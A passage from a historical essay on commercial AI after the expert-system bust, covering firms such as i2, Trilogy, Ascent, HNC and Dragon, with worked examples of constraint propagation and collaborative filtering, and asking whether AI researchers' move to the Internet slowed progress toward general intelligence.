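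Senator also counted title words at a conference that, until 1997, accepted only papers about AI applications already in use.

| Year | Papers | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

About half the papers from 1989 to 1993 had one of the two words in their titles, and about a quarter did from 1994 to 1996, assuming no title contained both. Companies evidently kept deploying such systems for several years after the shell market collapsed. Titles are a rough guide, though, since only four of the 23 papers on applications at the main American AI conference in 1982 had "expert" in the title.

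Senator thinks the boom in language models resembles the one in expert systems. He sees excitement again outpacing careful assessment, and thinks the technology may end up as one component of larger systems. He concedes that investment is far larger now, that some of the world's richest companies supply the special hardware, and that the models learn their knowledge from text instead of depending on people to encode it. The last difference matters most because it avoids the knowledge bottleneck.

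### What the failures imply about general intelligence

Apart from Cycorp, these companies were not trying to build general intelligence. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik explained in *Expert Systems* (1986) that programs that reasoned in very small steps were usually too slow for large practical problems, so only researchers used them. Practical expert systems mostly relied on ready-made tactics for one kind of problem. A company's failure because of unwanted office leases or a change in tax law is not evidence about whether machines can think.

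Like expert systems, relational databases, which store information in linked tables, came out of university and industrial laboratories, and start-ups with similar backers sold them in the 1980s. Oracle became one of the world's most successful software companies. Peter Friedland, a co-founder of IntelliCorp, thought the expert-system firms had simply lacked a leader as good as Oracle's Larry Ellison. The historian Thomas Haigh replied that somebody would have become a billionaire from databases even without Ellison.

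Haigh's argument is stronger because the same database program could store a bank's accounts or an airline's bookings, whereas an expert system needed new rules for each customer and more rules whenever the customer's business changed. This commercial problem came directly from the programs' inability to learn. Cheaper computers ruined the makers of Lisp machines and let people run expert systems on ordinary personal computers, but someone still had to write the rules. Later firms such as i2 and Trilogy did better by supplying much of the knowledge for one industry themselves, which made their products useful but no more general.

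The companies may also have slowed general AI by hiring its researchers. Symbolics took fourteen people from one laboratory. Some of what the companies learned also never reached universities. Peter Hart, whose firm Syntelligence built expert systems for banks and insurers, said its experience stayed inside the private company after a sale, so new graduate students could not build on it. But it isn't clear how much general AI lost. Many of the people who left MIT had already been spending most of their time building computers, and Lenat, who had helped found Teknowledge, went on to start Cyc.

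## Companies that sold narrow AI to businesses in the 1990s

By the early 1990s most investors avoided companies that called themselves AI firms. Several companies kept selling the technology under other names, and some did far better than the expert-system vendors had. Three of the four firms that looked promising at the end of Phillips's study sold software, and their founders came from the same laboratories as the founders whose companies had failed. The table adds three products that learned from data.

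| Firm | What it sold | AI inside | Later owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| i2 Technologies | Planning for factories and their suppliers | Scheduling methods | JDA Software (now Blue Yonder) from 2010 |
| Trilogy | Checking and pricing of complicated orders | Constraints and rules | Still in the founder's group |
| Ascent Technology | Scheduling of airport gates and staff | Scheduling methods and a small expert system | Independent in 1999 |
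| HNC Software | Detection of card fraud | Neural networks | Fair Isaac (now FICO) from 2002 |
| Bell Labs, through NCR | Reading of bank checks | Neural networks | NCR |
| Dragon Systems | Dictation | Statistical models of speech | Lernout & Hauspie from 2000, ScanSoft (later Nuance) from 2001, Microsoft from 2022 |

### i2 and the factory schedule

Sanjiv Sidhu, who had worked in the AI laboratory at Texas Instruments, founded i2 in Dallas in 1988 with Ken Sharma, according to the IT History Society's *i2 Technologies*. Their software, RHYTHM, planned production. A planner decides which job goes on which machine and when, and one late delivery can disrupt every job after it. Sidhu said that computers had previously lacked the power to represent a whole production process and work out the effects of a single change. Phillips credits i2 with waiting until that power was cheap. In 1995 i2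 added two scheduling programs from Carnegie Group, one of the old expert-system firms, to its product.

i2 went public in April 1996. Its reported revenue rose from about $101 million that year to $362 million in 1998 and more than $1.1 billion in 2000, when it had over 6,300 employees. But the American stock-market regulator found that i2 had misstated about $1 billion of licence revenue between 1998 and 2002. The SEC's *In the Matter of i2 Technologies, Inc* (2004) gives the corrections, which took $477 million off the figure for 2000 and left somewhat more than $620 million. It lists no net change for 1998. i2 paid a $10 million penalty and neither admitted nor denied the findings, as the SEC's *i2 Technologies, Inc. Settles Fraud Charges* (2004) explains.

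i2 wrongly counted the whole price of a licence as revenue as soon as it shipped the software, a practice familiar from the 1980s, though some of the products needed months of extra programming before a customer could use them. Employees called these products "vapor". Several times i2 changed the word "development" in a contract to "implementation", because it believed that the original wording could stop it from counting the whole fee immediately. In June 2001 an MIT professor whom i2 had hired told the company that certain products had largely become custom software. i2 still had the expert-system firms' problem of products that didn't work without consultants, although Phillips thought in 1999 that it had so far avoided most of the earlier generation's problems. By the regulator's account, i2's bookkeeping concealed this from investors.

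JDA Software bought i2 in January 2010 for about $604 million (Chain Store Age, *JDA Software completes acquisition of i2 Technologies*, 2010). Ten years earlier, i2 had paid $8.8 billion for a single acquisition. JDA later bought an AI company called Blue Yonder and took its name, citing the "massive impact" of AI and machine learning on its markets (Blue Yonder, 2020). Panasonic (2021) valued the combined business at $8.5 billion when it bought the remaining 80%, and Blue Yonder reported revenue of $1.42 billion for 2025. i2 is only one part of that business. It brought JDA about 400 of the merged firm's 6,000 customers. The AI label had frightened investors in 1990, but in November 2026 Blue Yonder was using it as a selling point, calling itself "the AI company for supply chain".

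### Trilogy and the valid order

Joe Liemandt left Stanford in his final year to start Trilogy with four fellow students, in 1989 according to The Harvard Crimson (1997) or 1990 according to Phillips. He had taken classes with Edward Feigenbaum, the expert-system pioneer. But the business magazine Colossus reports that he thought the technology was brittle and expensive, and that the troubles of IntelliCorp and Symbolics made it look like a bad field to enter. He got the idea for his product from a part-time job setting up office computers, where the equipment he ordered often arrived with parts that were missing or didn't work together.

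DEC had built XCON to prevent missing or incompatible parts in its own orders. Trilogy set out to sell a general version, SalesBuilder, to any manufacturer's sales staff. After hiring David Franke from MCC, the Austin research consortium where Lenat was building Cyc, Trilogy made its first big sale, worth $3.5 million, to Hewlett-Packard. Boeing and Alcatel later became customers. SalesBuilder combined if-then rules with constraints, which are statements about what must be true of any finished order.

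As a simple example of how constraints work, suppose a firm sells a small computer made of four parts plus a circuit board. The board comes with every machine and uses 30 watts.

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Processor | Standard (60 watts, $400) or fast (120 watts, $900) |
| Disks | One to four (20 watts and $150 each) |
| Cabinet | Small (room for two disks, $200) or large (room for four, $500) |
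| Power supply | 150 watts ($100) or 250 watts ($180) |

The disks must fit in the cabinet. The board, processor and disks together must not use more power than the supply provides. The 250-watt supply fits only in the large cabinet. Of the 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible orders, 13 meet these three constraints.

A customer asks for the fast processor and at least two disks. A salesperson who added up the cheapest parts would quote $1,500 for a machine that needs 190 watts and has a 150-watt supply. The program instead starts with every option open and crosses off the ones that can't work:

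1. The board, the fast processor and two disks need 30 + 120 + 40 = 190 watts, so it crosses off the 150-watt supply.
2. The 250-watt supply doesn't fit in the small cabinet, so it crosses off the small cabinet.
3. The large cabinet holds up to four disks, and four would bring the power to 230 watts, so two, three and four disks all work. The program offers the cheapest order, with two disks, at $1,880.

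Computer scientists call this constraint propagation. The same constraints work in the other direction. A shopkeeper who needs two disks and the small cabinet, to fit under a counter, can't use the 250-watt supply. The smaller supply leaves only 80 watts for the processor, so the program rules out the fast one. The rule "if the processor is fast, then choose the large supply" wouldn't help here, because it only works from the processor to the supply. Someone would have to write more rules for customers who start with the cabinet.

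Sometimes crossing off options isn't enough, and the program has to guess and then undo guesses that fail, which is called backtracking. Suppose a third customer wants at least three disks, and also wants either a fourth disk or the fast processor. Three disks rule out the small cabinet, but both power supplies still look possible, so the program guesses the cheaper one, which provides 150 watts. A fourth disk would bring the power needed to 170 watts and the fast processor would bring it to 210, so the program undoes its guess and takes the 250-watt supply. The cheapest order that then works has four disks and the standard processor, at $1,680.

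A product with thirty yes-or-no options has more than a billion possible combinations, which is the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had warned about. Configuration is often manageable anyway because each choice rules out many others. The system is also easier to maintain. If the firm introduces a 400-watt power supply, a clerk types in one line with its price, its power and the cabinets it fits, and the power constraint stays the same. This works only because a parts catalogue already lists the facts. The knowledge bottleneck was less severe here than in medicine or finance, where somebody had to extract the facts from an expert.

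Trilogy's customers paid a great deal for its software, and many got little from it. In a Stanford talk, *Guaranteeing Business Value to Customers*, Liemandt (2005) recalled checks of $25 million to $50 million. An IBM executive told him that Trilogy was like a health club with the best equipment on the market, where a member was in no better shape after a year. Jack Welch of General Electric shouted the same complaint. Liemandt at first answered the IBM executive that the software worked "according to spec". It presumably did, but a program that guarantees a valid order doesn't guarantee a profitable one.

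Trilogy changed its contracts in 2000 to charge customers a share of the gains that their own finance officers measured. The new services relied more on data than on constraints. Trilogy estimated the demand for Goodyear tyres in each postal district to decide whether a tyre should cost $50 or $52, and it tracked which cars people looked at on manufacturers' websites. In one of Liemandt's examples, a manufacturer was about to fit leather seats in 20% of the cars of one model when the web data suggested 70%. He was promoting the service, so the examples are surely among its best.

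Trilogy was private, and estimates of its size vary. Colossus gives revenue of $150 million in 1998, while Dayton Daily News' *Who is RideAustin's Joe Liemandt?* gives $250 million and 1,200 employees in the late 1990s, before heavy job cuts in 2001. Liemandt then made a much larger fortune by buying ageing business-software companies. The Progressive's *The For-Profit Private School Chain Using AI Teachers* (2026), which is hostile to him, says his firm kept their maintenance contracts, stopped most product development and replaced American staff with contractors paid as little as $15 an hour. Trilogy's configurator ended up in much the same position. Ignite Technologies (2016), another company in the group, took over selling it, and it later moved to a third, Aurea. Liemandt has since put $1 billion into AI software for teaching children.

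### Ascent and the airport gate

Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, founded Ascent in 1986 with three colleagues. They had no product in mind and took no venture capital. A friend from Harvard Business School suggested airlines, which were still assigning aircraft to gates by moving magnets on a board. In 1987 Ascent began building a gate-management system with Continental Airlines. The expert system inside it was small, and most of the work went into connecting it to the airline's other software. Continental worried that a start-up might disappear, so the contract let either company keep the system if the other went bankrupt. Ascent kept it after Continental went bankrupt.

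A few lean years followed, until the Gulf War of 1991, when the American military had to move troops and supplies to the Gulf in a hurry. Ascent's staff spent ten weeks writing a planning program called DART, and flew to an Air Force base near St Louis every week. BBN, a much larger contractor, also worked on DART, so Phillips's account, which comes from Winston, probably gives Ascent too much credit. *21st-Century AI* (Menzies 2003) repeats DARPA's claim that AI planning programs saved more money in that war than the agency had spent on AI research over decades. The claim is hard to check, and DARPA needed to justify that research to Congress.

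Ascent could point to its wartime work when selling to commercial customers. According to Winston, the software was soon saving Delta Air Lines $50,000 to $100,000 a day at its Atlanta hub. By 1999 airports in Hong Kong, Oslo and Kuala Lumpur were using it. Ascent still had only about 30 employees and got a third of its revenue from DARPA. It was a sound small business that did one job well, but it had no obvious way to grow to the size of i2.

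### Fraud, checks and dictation

Robert Hecht-Nielsen and Todd Gutschow founded HNC Software in San Diego in 1986. Like the Lisp-machine makers, they first sold special hardware, in their case for running neural networks. They did better with Falcon, a program released in 1992 that scored each card payment for the likelihood of fraud by comparing it with the cardholder's usual spending. Its neural network learned to do this from past transactions that banks had marked as honest or fraudulent. HNC went public in 1995, and in 2002 the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac bought it for about $800 million in shares. Fair Isaac, now called FICO, still sells Falcon.

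A fraud detector can be wrong about most of the payments it flags and still save a bank money. If 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and a network catches 60% of the frauds and wrongly flags one honest payment in 200, the bank makes about 5,600 phone calls, of which only 600, or about one in nine, concern a real fraud. If each call costs $3 and each fraud caught saves $300, the bank spends about $17,000 to save $180,000. A general assistant that gave wrong answers eight times out of nine would be worthless. Much of narrow AI's commercial advantage came from jobs like this, where people could cheaply check the machine's doubtful answers.

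Check reading worked in the same way. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* traces the system to work on handwritten digits that began at Bell Labs in the mid-1980s. The US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes, supplied training examples. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were among the system's creators. Checks are harder to read than single digits because people run their digits together, so the program split the amount in several ways, had a neural network score the pieces, and chose the split with the best total. NCR built the system into its check-reading machines in 1996. In a 1998 paper, LeCun's team reported that on business checks the system read 82% of the amounts correctly, misread 1%, and rejected 17%, which a clerk could then type in. By then it was reading several million checks a day.

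James and Janet Baker founded Dragon Systems after leaving IBM. Its dictation software relied on probabilities. The words "right" and "write" sound the same, but "right" follows "turn" far more often, so a program that has counted word pairs in a large body of text can usually pick the correct one without knowing what the words mean. Finding enough text was difficult before the Web. IBM's speech group got much of its text, about 100 million words, from legal documents that the company had digitized while defending itself against an antitrust case.

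The Bakers sold Dragon in 2000 to Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian speech company, for shares worth more than $500 million. Within months investigators found that Lernout & Hauspie had invented much of its revenue, and the shares became worthless. ScanSoft bought Dragon's technology out of Lernout & Hauspie's bankruptcy and renamed itself Nuance, which Microsoft bought in 2022 for $19.7 billion. Microsoft now uses the Dragon name for an assistant that writes doctors' notes.

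### Why these firms did better

All six products ran on ordinary computers, at least by the time they sold well. Each did a specific job that customers already understood, and most began in a single industry. The makers supplied the knowledge themselves or had the program learn it, whereas the shell vendors had left that to the buyer. Phillips makes similar points about Trilogy, which wrote its software in the common language C++ and started with one industry, computers.

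These traits did not guarantee success. Applied Expert Systems also chose one industry and built that industry's knowledge into its program, but the program needed a Lisp workstation and sales collapsed. The comparison suggests that cheap, standard hardware mattered a lot, but it rests on a handful of firms. i2 and Trilogy had all the advantages, yet many of their customers couldn't put the software to good use.

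A worse problem with the sample is that companies that left behind a famous product are the easiest to trace. Nobody seems to have compiled a complete list of the AI start-ups of the 1990s. Dozens may have chosen one industry, ordinary hardware and built-in knowledge, then failed without anyone recording that they had used AI.

Companies that avoided the AI label are hard to count, even if they succeeded. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *AI By Any Other Name* (2005) recalls that after the bust, the surest way to kill a product was to call it AI, so vendors sold practical applications without using the term. But some companies were open about AI. The business press linked Trilogy with AI in the 1990s, and Ascent's website listed artificial intelligence among its technologies in 1999. Even so, these companies sold customers practical results, such as a correct order or an available airport gate.

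### What came back to AI research

Companies that sold scheduling and configuration software used more AI research than they produced. AI journals published a growing amount of work on constraints in the early 2000s, and industry used it, but i2 and Trilogy spent their money on sales and on adapting software to each customer. Their programs became ordinary business software. In 1999 Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the Shakey robot project, warned the main American AI conference that this kind of success could break up the field, as neighbouring disciplines took over its useful parts. Menzies, who reports the warning, was less worried. He thought the goal of human-level intelligence would keep attracting talented students, who could earn a living from narrow AI while they worked on it.

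The companies don't seem to have taken many people away from research toward artificial general intelligence. Liemandt estimated that Trilogy brought 900 recruits to Austin in five years, and Steve Ballmer said that Microsoft lost more recruits to Trilogy than to any other company. But these recruits were mostly new graduates who would otherwise have written other software. Winston ran the MIT laboratory until 1997, eleven years after he co-founded Ascent.

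The products that learned from data contributed much more to research. Speech researchers showed that a simple program trained on a great deal of text could beat elaborate hand-written grammar, and by about 1992 this approach had become standard in language research. Speech recognition also gave researchers a task on which anyone could measure improvement. In 2009 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students tested their methods on it, and within months they matched a system that Microsoft had been developing for more than a decade.

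Check reading contributed most directly to later AI. The digit network was an early convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image, and Hinton's students used a much larger one to win the image-recognition contest of 2012. A narrow commercial product had helped to pay for a method that later turned out to be general. Its sponsor was unusual, because Bell Labs belonged to a telephone company rich enough to support research for a decade before there was anything to sell. That support didn't last. In 1996, the year the check reader went on the market, AT&T, which owned both Bell Labs and NCR, broke itself up, and the researchers and the product ended up in different companies.

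## AI researchers who went into the Internet and distributed computing

The companies that sold scheduling and fraud-detection software in the 1990s hired few people who had been working toward general intelligence. The Internet employed far more of them. From about 1994 it needed programs to search, rank and compare huge amounts of text, and AI researchers had been writing such programs for years. Perhaps general AI stalled because the people who might have built it went to work on the Web.

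In a short blog post, *Did Web Search Kill Artificial Intelligence?*, Matthew Hurst argued that creating AI takes a very large share of the clever people coming out of software engineering, robotics, psychology and linguistics, along with industry's money and focus. Instead, he wrote, "the best and the brightest" were joining web companies whose search engines did not understand language. He wondered where AI would be without web search, but gave no figures.

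A reply with the same title, *Did Web Search kill Artificial Intelligence?*, granted that there would have been more papers and more attempts if researchers had stayed in AI, but argued that there would have been no substantial advance. In sixty years, it said, AI had succeeded only at tightly defined tasks. It also argued that computers are deterministic and so can't have the kind of insight that produces new mathematics, but AI systems running on ordinary computers have since proved major theorems. The simpler point, that more people using the same methods might have got no further, is still a serious objection to Hurst.

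Others at the time thought the Web was the best thing to happen to AI in years. O'Leary (1997), in *The Internet, Intranets, and the AI Renaissance*, admitted that many expert systems had been too narrow or too brittle, but called the Web a perfect environment for AI. The Web already held an estimated 50 to 120 million pages, and people needed help finding what they wanted.

Hurst's complaint combines three claims, each of which could be true even if the next is false: AI researchers left for the Internet and distributed computing, they would otherwise have worked toward general intelligence, and their leaving slowed progress toward it.

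### Eight people who moved

The table lists people with some background in AI who did well-known work on the Internet.

| Who | Background in AI | Internet work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oren Etzioni | Software agents at the University of Washington | MetaCrawler (1995), Netbot (sold 1997) | Stayed a professor, later ran the Allen Institute for AI |
| Daniel Weld | Planning programs at the same university | Netbot | Stayed a professor |
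| Pattie Maes | Insect-like robots at MIT | Firefly (1995, sold 1998) | More start-ups, while staying at MIT |
| Michael Mauldin | Text-skimming programs at Carnegie Mellon | Lycos (1994) | Started a chatbot company |
| Ramanathan Guha | Cyc, until 1994 | Web metadata at Apple and Netscape | Google |
| Peter Norvig | Language understanding; co-author of the standard AI textbook | Junglee (sold 1998) | NASA, then Google |
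| Brewster Kahle | Engineer at Thinking Machines | WAIS, an early system for publishing text over networks | Internet Archive |
| William Yeager | Programmer for Stanford's medical AI computing project | Router software, from about 1980 | Stayed in networking |

Etzioni's group had been building softbots, short for software robots, since 1991. The user states a goal and the softbot works out how to achieve it, using a description of what each of its tools requires and produces. Suppose a user asks one to send a paper to a robotics professor named Smith at Stanford. Sending mail requires an address, a directory turns a full name into an address, and a department's staff list supplies full names. Working backward from the goal, the softbot determines that it should read the staff list first. This is the backward chaining used in expert systems, applied to network services instead of a specialist's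 rules.

In 1995 Etzioni's student Erik Selberg suggested trying something much simpler, MetaCrawler, which sent a user's search to several search engines at once. Its traffic grew to millions of searches a day, Etzioni recalled in *VIP Q&A with Oren Etzioni* (Elad, 2001). By Etzioni's account it was still a softbot, but it followed the same plan for every search, so it did not need to devise one.

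Etzioni and Weld then founded Netbot, which CoMotion's *NETbot* describes as the first commercial price-comparison service on the Internet. The web portal Excite bought it in 1997, @Home bought Excite in 1999, and the merged firm went bankrupt in 2001. By then Etzioni had been chief technology officer of another Internet company and was a partner in a venture-capital firm, but he was still teaching.

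Maes took a doctorate in Brussels and grew frustrated with the slow pace of practical progress in AI. According to strategy+business' *Pattie Maes and Her Agents Provocateurs*, she wrote to Rodney Brooks in 1989 that she had money and was coming over for two months to work with him. They built small robots that stumbled at first and gradually learned to walk. In 1991 she founded the Software Agents Group at MIT's Media Lab. She wanted programs that would watch what a person did and take over the repetitive parts, an approach she called "intelligence augmentation — IA rather than AI".

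Maes's company Firefly recommended music and other products to shoppers. She usually worked there one day a week and never ran it. Microsoft bought it in 1998 for $40 million in shares, and was more interested in Firefly's system for storing users' personal data than in its recommendations. A rival, Net Perceptions, supplied similar software to Amazon and was worth more than $1.7 billion in January 2000. That year Maes planned to leave the Media Lab within eighteen months, but she stayed.

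Mauldin is the clearest example of what researchers gave up when they moved to the Web. The program he wrote for his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon retrieved documents partly by meaning, using a descendant of FRUMP, the newspaper-skimming program from Roger Schank's laboratory at Yale. FRUMP had handled about fifty subjects. The Web covered every subject, and nobody was going to write down knowledge about all of them. Lycos, which Mauldin began in 1994, indexed the words on each page without trying to understand them.

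FRUMP's approach survived where the subject was narrow. O'Leary describes Eloise, a program at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen that searched company filings by predicting what a document would contain and then checking. It correctly identified 85% of the cases in a test database where companies were changing their bylaws to create a new class of stock.

Guha had helped lead Cyc, Lenat's attempt to write down common-sense knowledge. Cyc stored facts as statements about things and their properties, such as who employs a certain person. At Apple and then Netscape, Guha designed formats for making the same kind of statement about web pages, such as who wrote a certain page. These formats led to RDF, a standard for describing data on the Web. He is the only person in the table who came directly from a project that openly aimed at general intelligence.

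Junglee, where Peter Norvig was chief scientist, collected job advertisements and product listings from many websites and merged them into one database. Amazon bought the company in 1998. Norvig had written a thesis at Berkeley in the 1980s on making computers understand stories, but he had worked on other software before joining Junglee.

Kahle and Yeager worked on AI projects more as engineers than as researchers. Thinking Machines built computers with thousands of small processors, originally intended for AI. Kahle found that such a machine could search a very large text collection by having every processor check its own share at once. Yeager wrote software that let incompatible networks at Stanford exchange data. Cisco licensed the software in 1987 and built its early business on it. Yeager's AI project thus helped create the Internet, a decade before the Internet could have drawn researchers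 away from AI.

There is little sign that AI was used to run the Internet itself. Members of an Internet history mailing list discussed the question in June 2026. Denny, formerly of the research institute SRI, suggested a few programmes from the 1990s that might have tried it, but could not name a specific project (Denny 2026, *History of AI and Internet*). Yeager replied more broadly that AI "was never a silo" and had always depended on other technologies.

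### What AI and distributed computing had in common

AI researchers could move easily into distributed computing because the two fields had been working on some of the same problems. Raj Reddy's speech-recognition programs at Carnegie Mellon used many separate processes that communicated through a shared store called a blackboard instead of calling one another directly. One process might post a guess at a sound, another might post a guess at the word containing it, and a third might reject the word because it made no grammatical sense. Anyone who had worked on such a system already knew a good deal about how to make independent programs cooperate, which is the central difficulty of distributed computing.

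Software agents extended this to programs with different owners. IBM had six researchers studying what would happen when billions of agents haggled with one another, and one of them, Jeff Kephart, warned of price wars that might last ten minutes or ten hours. If two shops each have an agent that undercuts the other by 1%, and one of them acts every half minute, a $100 item falls to about $80 after 22 cuts, or eleven minutes. Each agent follows a sensible rule, but the shops lose a fifth of their revenue on the item. Price comparison soon became routine on the Web, but haggling agents for ordinary shoppers did not.

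Expert systems moved into distributed computing under another name. According to Communications of the ACM, the rule-based software of the 1980s became "business logic" in the 1990s. A bank that ran everything on one mainframe in 1980 might by 1995 have had separate programs on separate machines for its tellers, cash machines and telephone service. If each program had its own copy of the rule about who may go overdrawn, the copies would soon differ. So the bank would put the rule on one server, and the other programs would query it for decisions. This separation of rules from the rest of the software had also defined expert systems.

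Rules also became common in network security and message handling. O'Leary gives the example of IBM's Globenet, which sent agents to collect messages about IBM products from online discussion groups. If a message came from a certain group and contained the word "mobile", a rule could put it in the folder for laptops. These techniques would have been familiar to an expert-systems programmer in 1985. Early tests suggested that Globenet raised the productivity of IBM's support staff by more than 30%.

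Other agents learned what to do from their users. WebWatcher, from Carnegie Mellon, followed people as they browsed and highlighted the links it predicted they would want. In one experiment it was right about 43% of the time, close to the 47.5% for people who knew the pages, but even they did badly at the task. Users followed its advice only about half the time.

### How Firefly recommended music

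Firefly's method, collaborative filtering, was probably the agent researchers' most influential contribution to the Web. It finds people whose past opinions resemble yours and recommends what they liked. According to O'Leary, Firefly measured the resemblance by statistical correlation.

In a simple version, four people rate albums from 1 (terrible) to 7 (wonderful), with 4 as neutral. Ann hasn't heard album E, and the program has to predict how she would rate it.

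| | Ann | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Album A | 7 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Album B | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Album C | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Album D | 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Album E | ? | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Similarity to Ann | | 0.92 | −0.96 | 0.45 |

1. Subtract 4 from every rating, so that likes are positive and dislikes negative. For albums A to D, Ann has +3, +2, −2, −3 and Ben has +2, +3, −3, −2.
2. Multiply Ann's number by Ben's for each album and add the results: 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24. The sum is large when two people like and dislike the same things.
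3. Divide by the largest value the sum could have, given how strong their opinions are. This is the square root of the product of their sums of squares. Ann's squares add up to 26 and so do Ben's, so the similarity is 24 / 26 = 0.92. Carla, who has nearly the opposite taste, gets −0.96.
4. Average the ratings of album E by the people who resemble Ann, and count the closest ones most. Ben's 6 and Dev's 3 give (0.92 × 6 + 0.45 × 3) / (0.92 + 0.45) = 5.0.

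A plain average of everyone's ratings would have been 3.7, so the program recommends an album that most people would not. A more refined version would also use Carla's rating, since her dislike of E suggests that Ann will like it.

The calculation used no facts about the music itself, so nobody had to interview a critic or write a rule about jazz, and the method avoided the knowledge bottleneck. This was narrow AI, but it worked in many shops. The same program could recommend books or films to anyone who had rated some, which made it easier to sell than an expert system. But it couldn't recommend an album that nobody had rated, and it contained no information about why Ann liked what she liked.

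### Did many AI researchers leave?

Eight careers can't show how many researchers moved, especially since these eight are remembered because their projects did well. Some also left AI less completely than others. Etzioni, Weld and Maes kept their university posts, and many of their colleagues considered agents part of AI. According to Menzies, the challenges Nils Nilsson proposed in 1999 to hold the field together included designs for softbots and languages for agents to communicate with one another.

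Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, reports no evidence that established AI professors moved to other areas of computer science in large numbers, or that universities dropped their AI courses. In 1991, well into the slump, the main American computing societies named AI and robotics as one of ten areas that every computer-science student should study. Some researchers did change direction, but not always because of the Internet. Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, had turned from AI to the study of how people use computers before the Web existed. He later supervised Larry Page, who left Stanford to found Google.

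Haigh thinks the slump affected younger people more. AI grants became harder to get, so there were fewer openings for doctoral students and new PhDs.

Conference attendance fell much more sharply than the number of professors. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* puts attendance at the main American AI conference in 1986 at about 5,100. But the conference had 110 commercial exhibitors, and many attendees must have been selling expert systems or thinking of buying one. When that market collapsed, they had no reason to come back.

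The timing of the fall in attendance also does not fit the Internet explanation well. Menzies found that attendance at this conference was stable from 1995, when commercial use of the Web was only beginning, so most of the fall came earlier. Haigh's figures, which combine several AI conferences, reach their lowest point around 1999, so the end of the decline did overlap with the Internet boom. Attendance recovered fully in the early 2010s, by which time researchers were spread over about a dozen specialised conferences.

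The first jobs of new doctorates are better evidence, because they show where people went. The Computing Research Association (CRA) surveys the American and Canadian departments that award doctorates in computing. Its 2000–01 results, which accompanied Bryant and Vardi's *Hope for More Balance in Supply and Demand* (2002), include first jobs by specialty for the graduates whose jobs the departments knew.

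| Specialty | Graduates | Went to industry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and architecture | 70 | 46 | 66% |
| Operating systems and networks | 142 | 86 | 61% |
| Programming languages | 42 | 24 | 57% |
| Databases and information systems | 79 | 44 | 56% |
| Software engineering | 60 | 29 | 48% |
| Graphics and human interfaces | 78 | 32 | 41% |
| AI and robotics | 120 | 45 | 38% |
| Numerical analysis | 35 | 11 | 31% |
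| Theory and algorithms | 65 | 20 | 31% |
| Other or unknown | 62 | 29 | 47% |
| All | 753 | 366 | 49% |

AI graduates were less likely than most to go into industry. Just over half, 63 of 120, took jobs at universities, compared with 43% of all graduates in the survey. If the Internet was drawing people away from any specialty, it was networking and databases. Some of the 45 AI graduates who went into industry would have joined corporate research laboratories, and the survey doesn't show how many joined Internet companies.

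These figures cover only one year, which straddles the collapse of the Internet boom, but an earlier survey suggests that the boom years were not very different. Dexter and Morris (1999), in *Ph.D. Enrollment Up for the Third Straight Year*, compared specialties with first jobs for 1997–98 and found "no discernable new patterns" since the year before. They also reported that departments had failed to fill 156 tenure-track posts, so universities were short of computer scientists, though Minsky had complained that his students could find no academic jobs. His complaint was probably true of the early 1990s. Andrews (1994), in *Ph.D.s Holding Steady*, found that departments had stopped growing and expected little growth in the next five years.

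Vegso's *CRA Taulbee Trends* gives a longer series for all new computing doctorates but does not divide them by specialty. I have added up the three kinds of university job.

| Academic year | Universities | Industry | Outside the US and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–85 | 50% | 34% | 10% |
| 1993–94 | 36% | 38% | 18% |
| 1996–97 | 36% | 54% | 5% |
| 2000–01 | 43% | 49% | 4% |
| 2002–03 | 63% | 29% | 4% |
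| 2006–07 | 33% | 54% | 10% |

The share of graduates who took jobs in industry rose by 16 points between 1993–94 and 1996–97. The share who took jobs outside North America fell, while the universities' share did not change. The universities' share had fallen earlier, between 1985 and 1994, when hardly anyone could make money from the Internet.

These surveys leave out people who quit their doctorates to start companies, as both of Google's founders did, and people who left in mid-career, like Guha. They also don't show whether AI graduates were more or less likely to go into industry in the 1980s, because CRA first asked about specialties in the 1993–94 survey. Some AI researchers left for the Internet, including some very able ones, but there is no sign of a mass departure.

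### Would they have worked on general intelligence?

Of the eight people in the table, only Guha clearly left a project that aimed at general intelligence. Yeager had never been an AI researcher. In 1991, four years before Firefly, Maes gave up on machines that think and turned to machines that help people. Without the Web, she would presumably have gone on building assistants for something else.

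Etzioni is the hardest case. He had argued against Brooks that researchers could study complete agents inside real software, so he saw the softbot as a way to study intelligence in general. A program that accepts any request and plans how to meet it is much more general than one that always queries the same search engines. Etzioni's success on the Web came from the simpler program, which is some evidence for Hurst. But his group also kept working on harder problems. It later tried to get past the keyword search that Hurst complained about by building the question-answering system that Hayes tested on old baseball scores.

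In 1991 Brooks complained that AI researchers had retreated into subproblems. He exaggerated, since Lenat was still aiming at general intelligence, but if Brooks was even roughly right, the Internet could have drawn few people away from that goal. A typical AI student who turned down a web company in 1995 would have gone into planning, vision or speech, or to a bank.

Better evidence would not be very hard to collect. Somebody could take every AI thesis from ten leading departments between 1980 and 2000, ask readers who knew nothing of the writers' later careers to judge whether each was a step toward a general system or a solution to one problem, and look up where each writer was working five and ten years later. Hurst would be right about this part if the people who wrote the more general theses left for Internet companies in large numbers after 1995, and if similar people had stayed in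 the field before that. Nobody seems to have done such a study.

### Did their leaving slow progress?

Departments reported 129 new doctorates in AI and robotics in 2000–01, so a shift of ten percentage points toward industry would have meant only about 13 people a year. Even a loss that small could have mattered, because a few people can make a great difference to a small field, as Hinton and his two students did in speech recognition.

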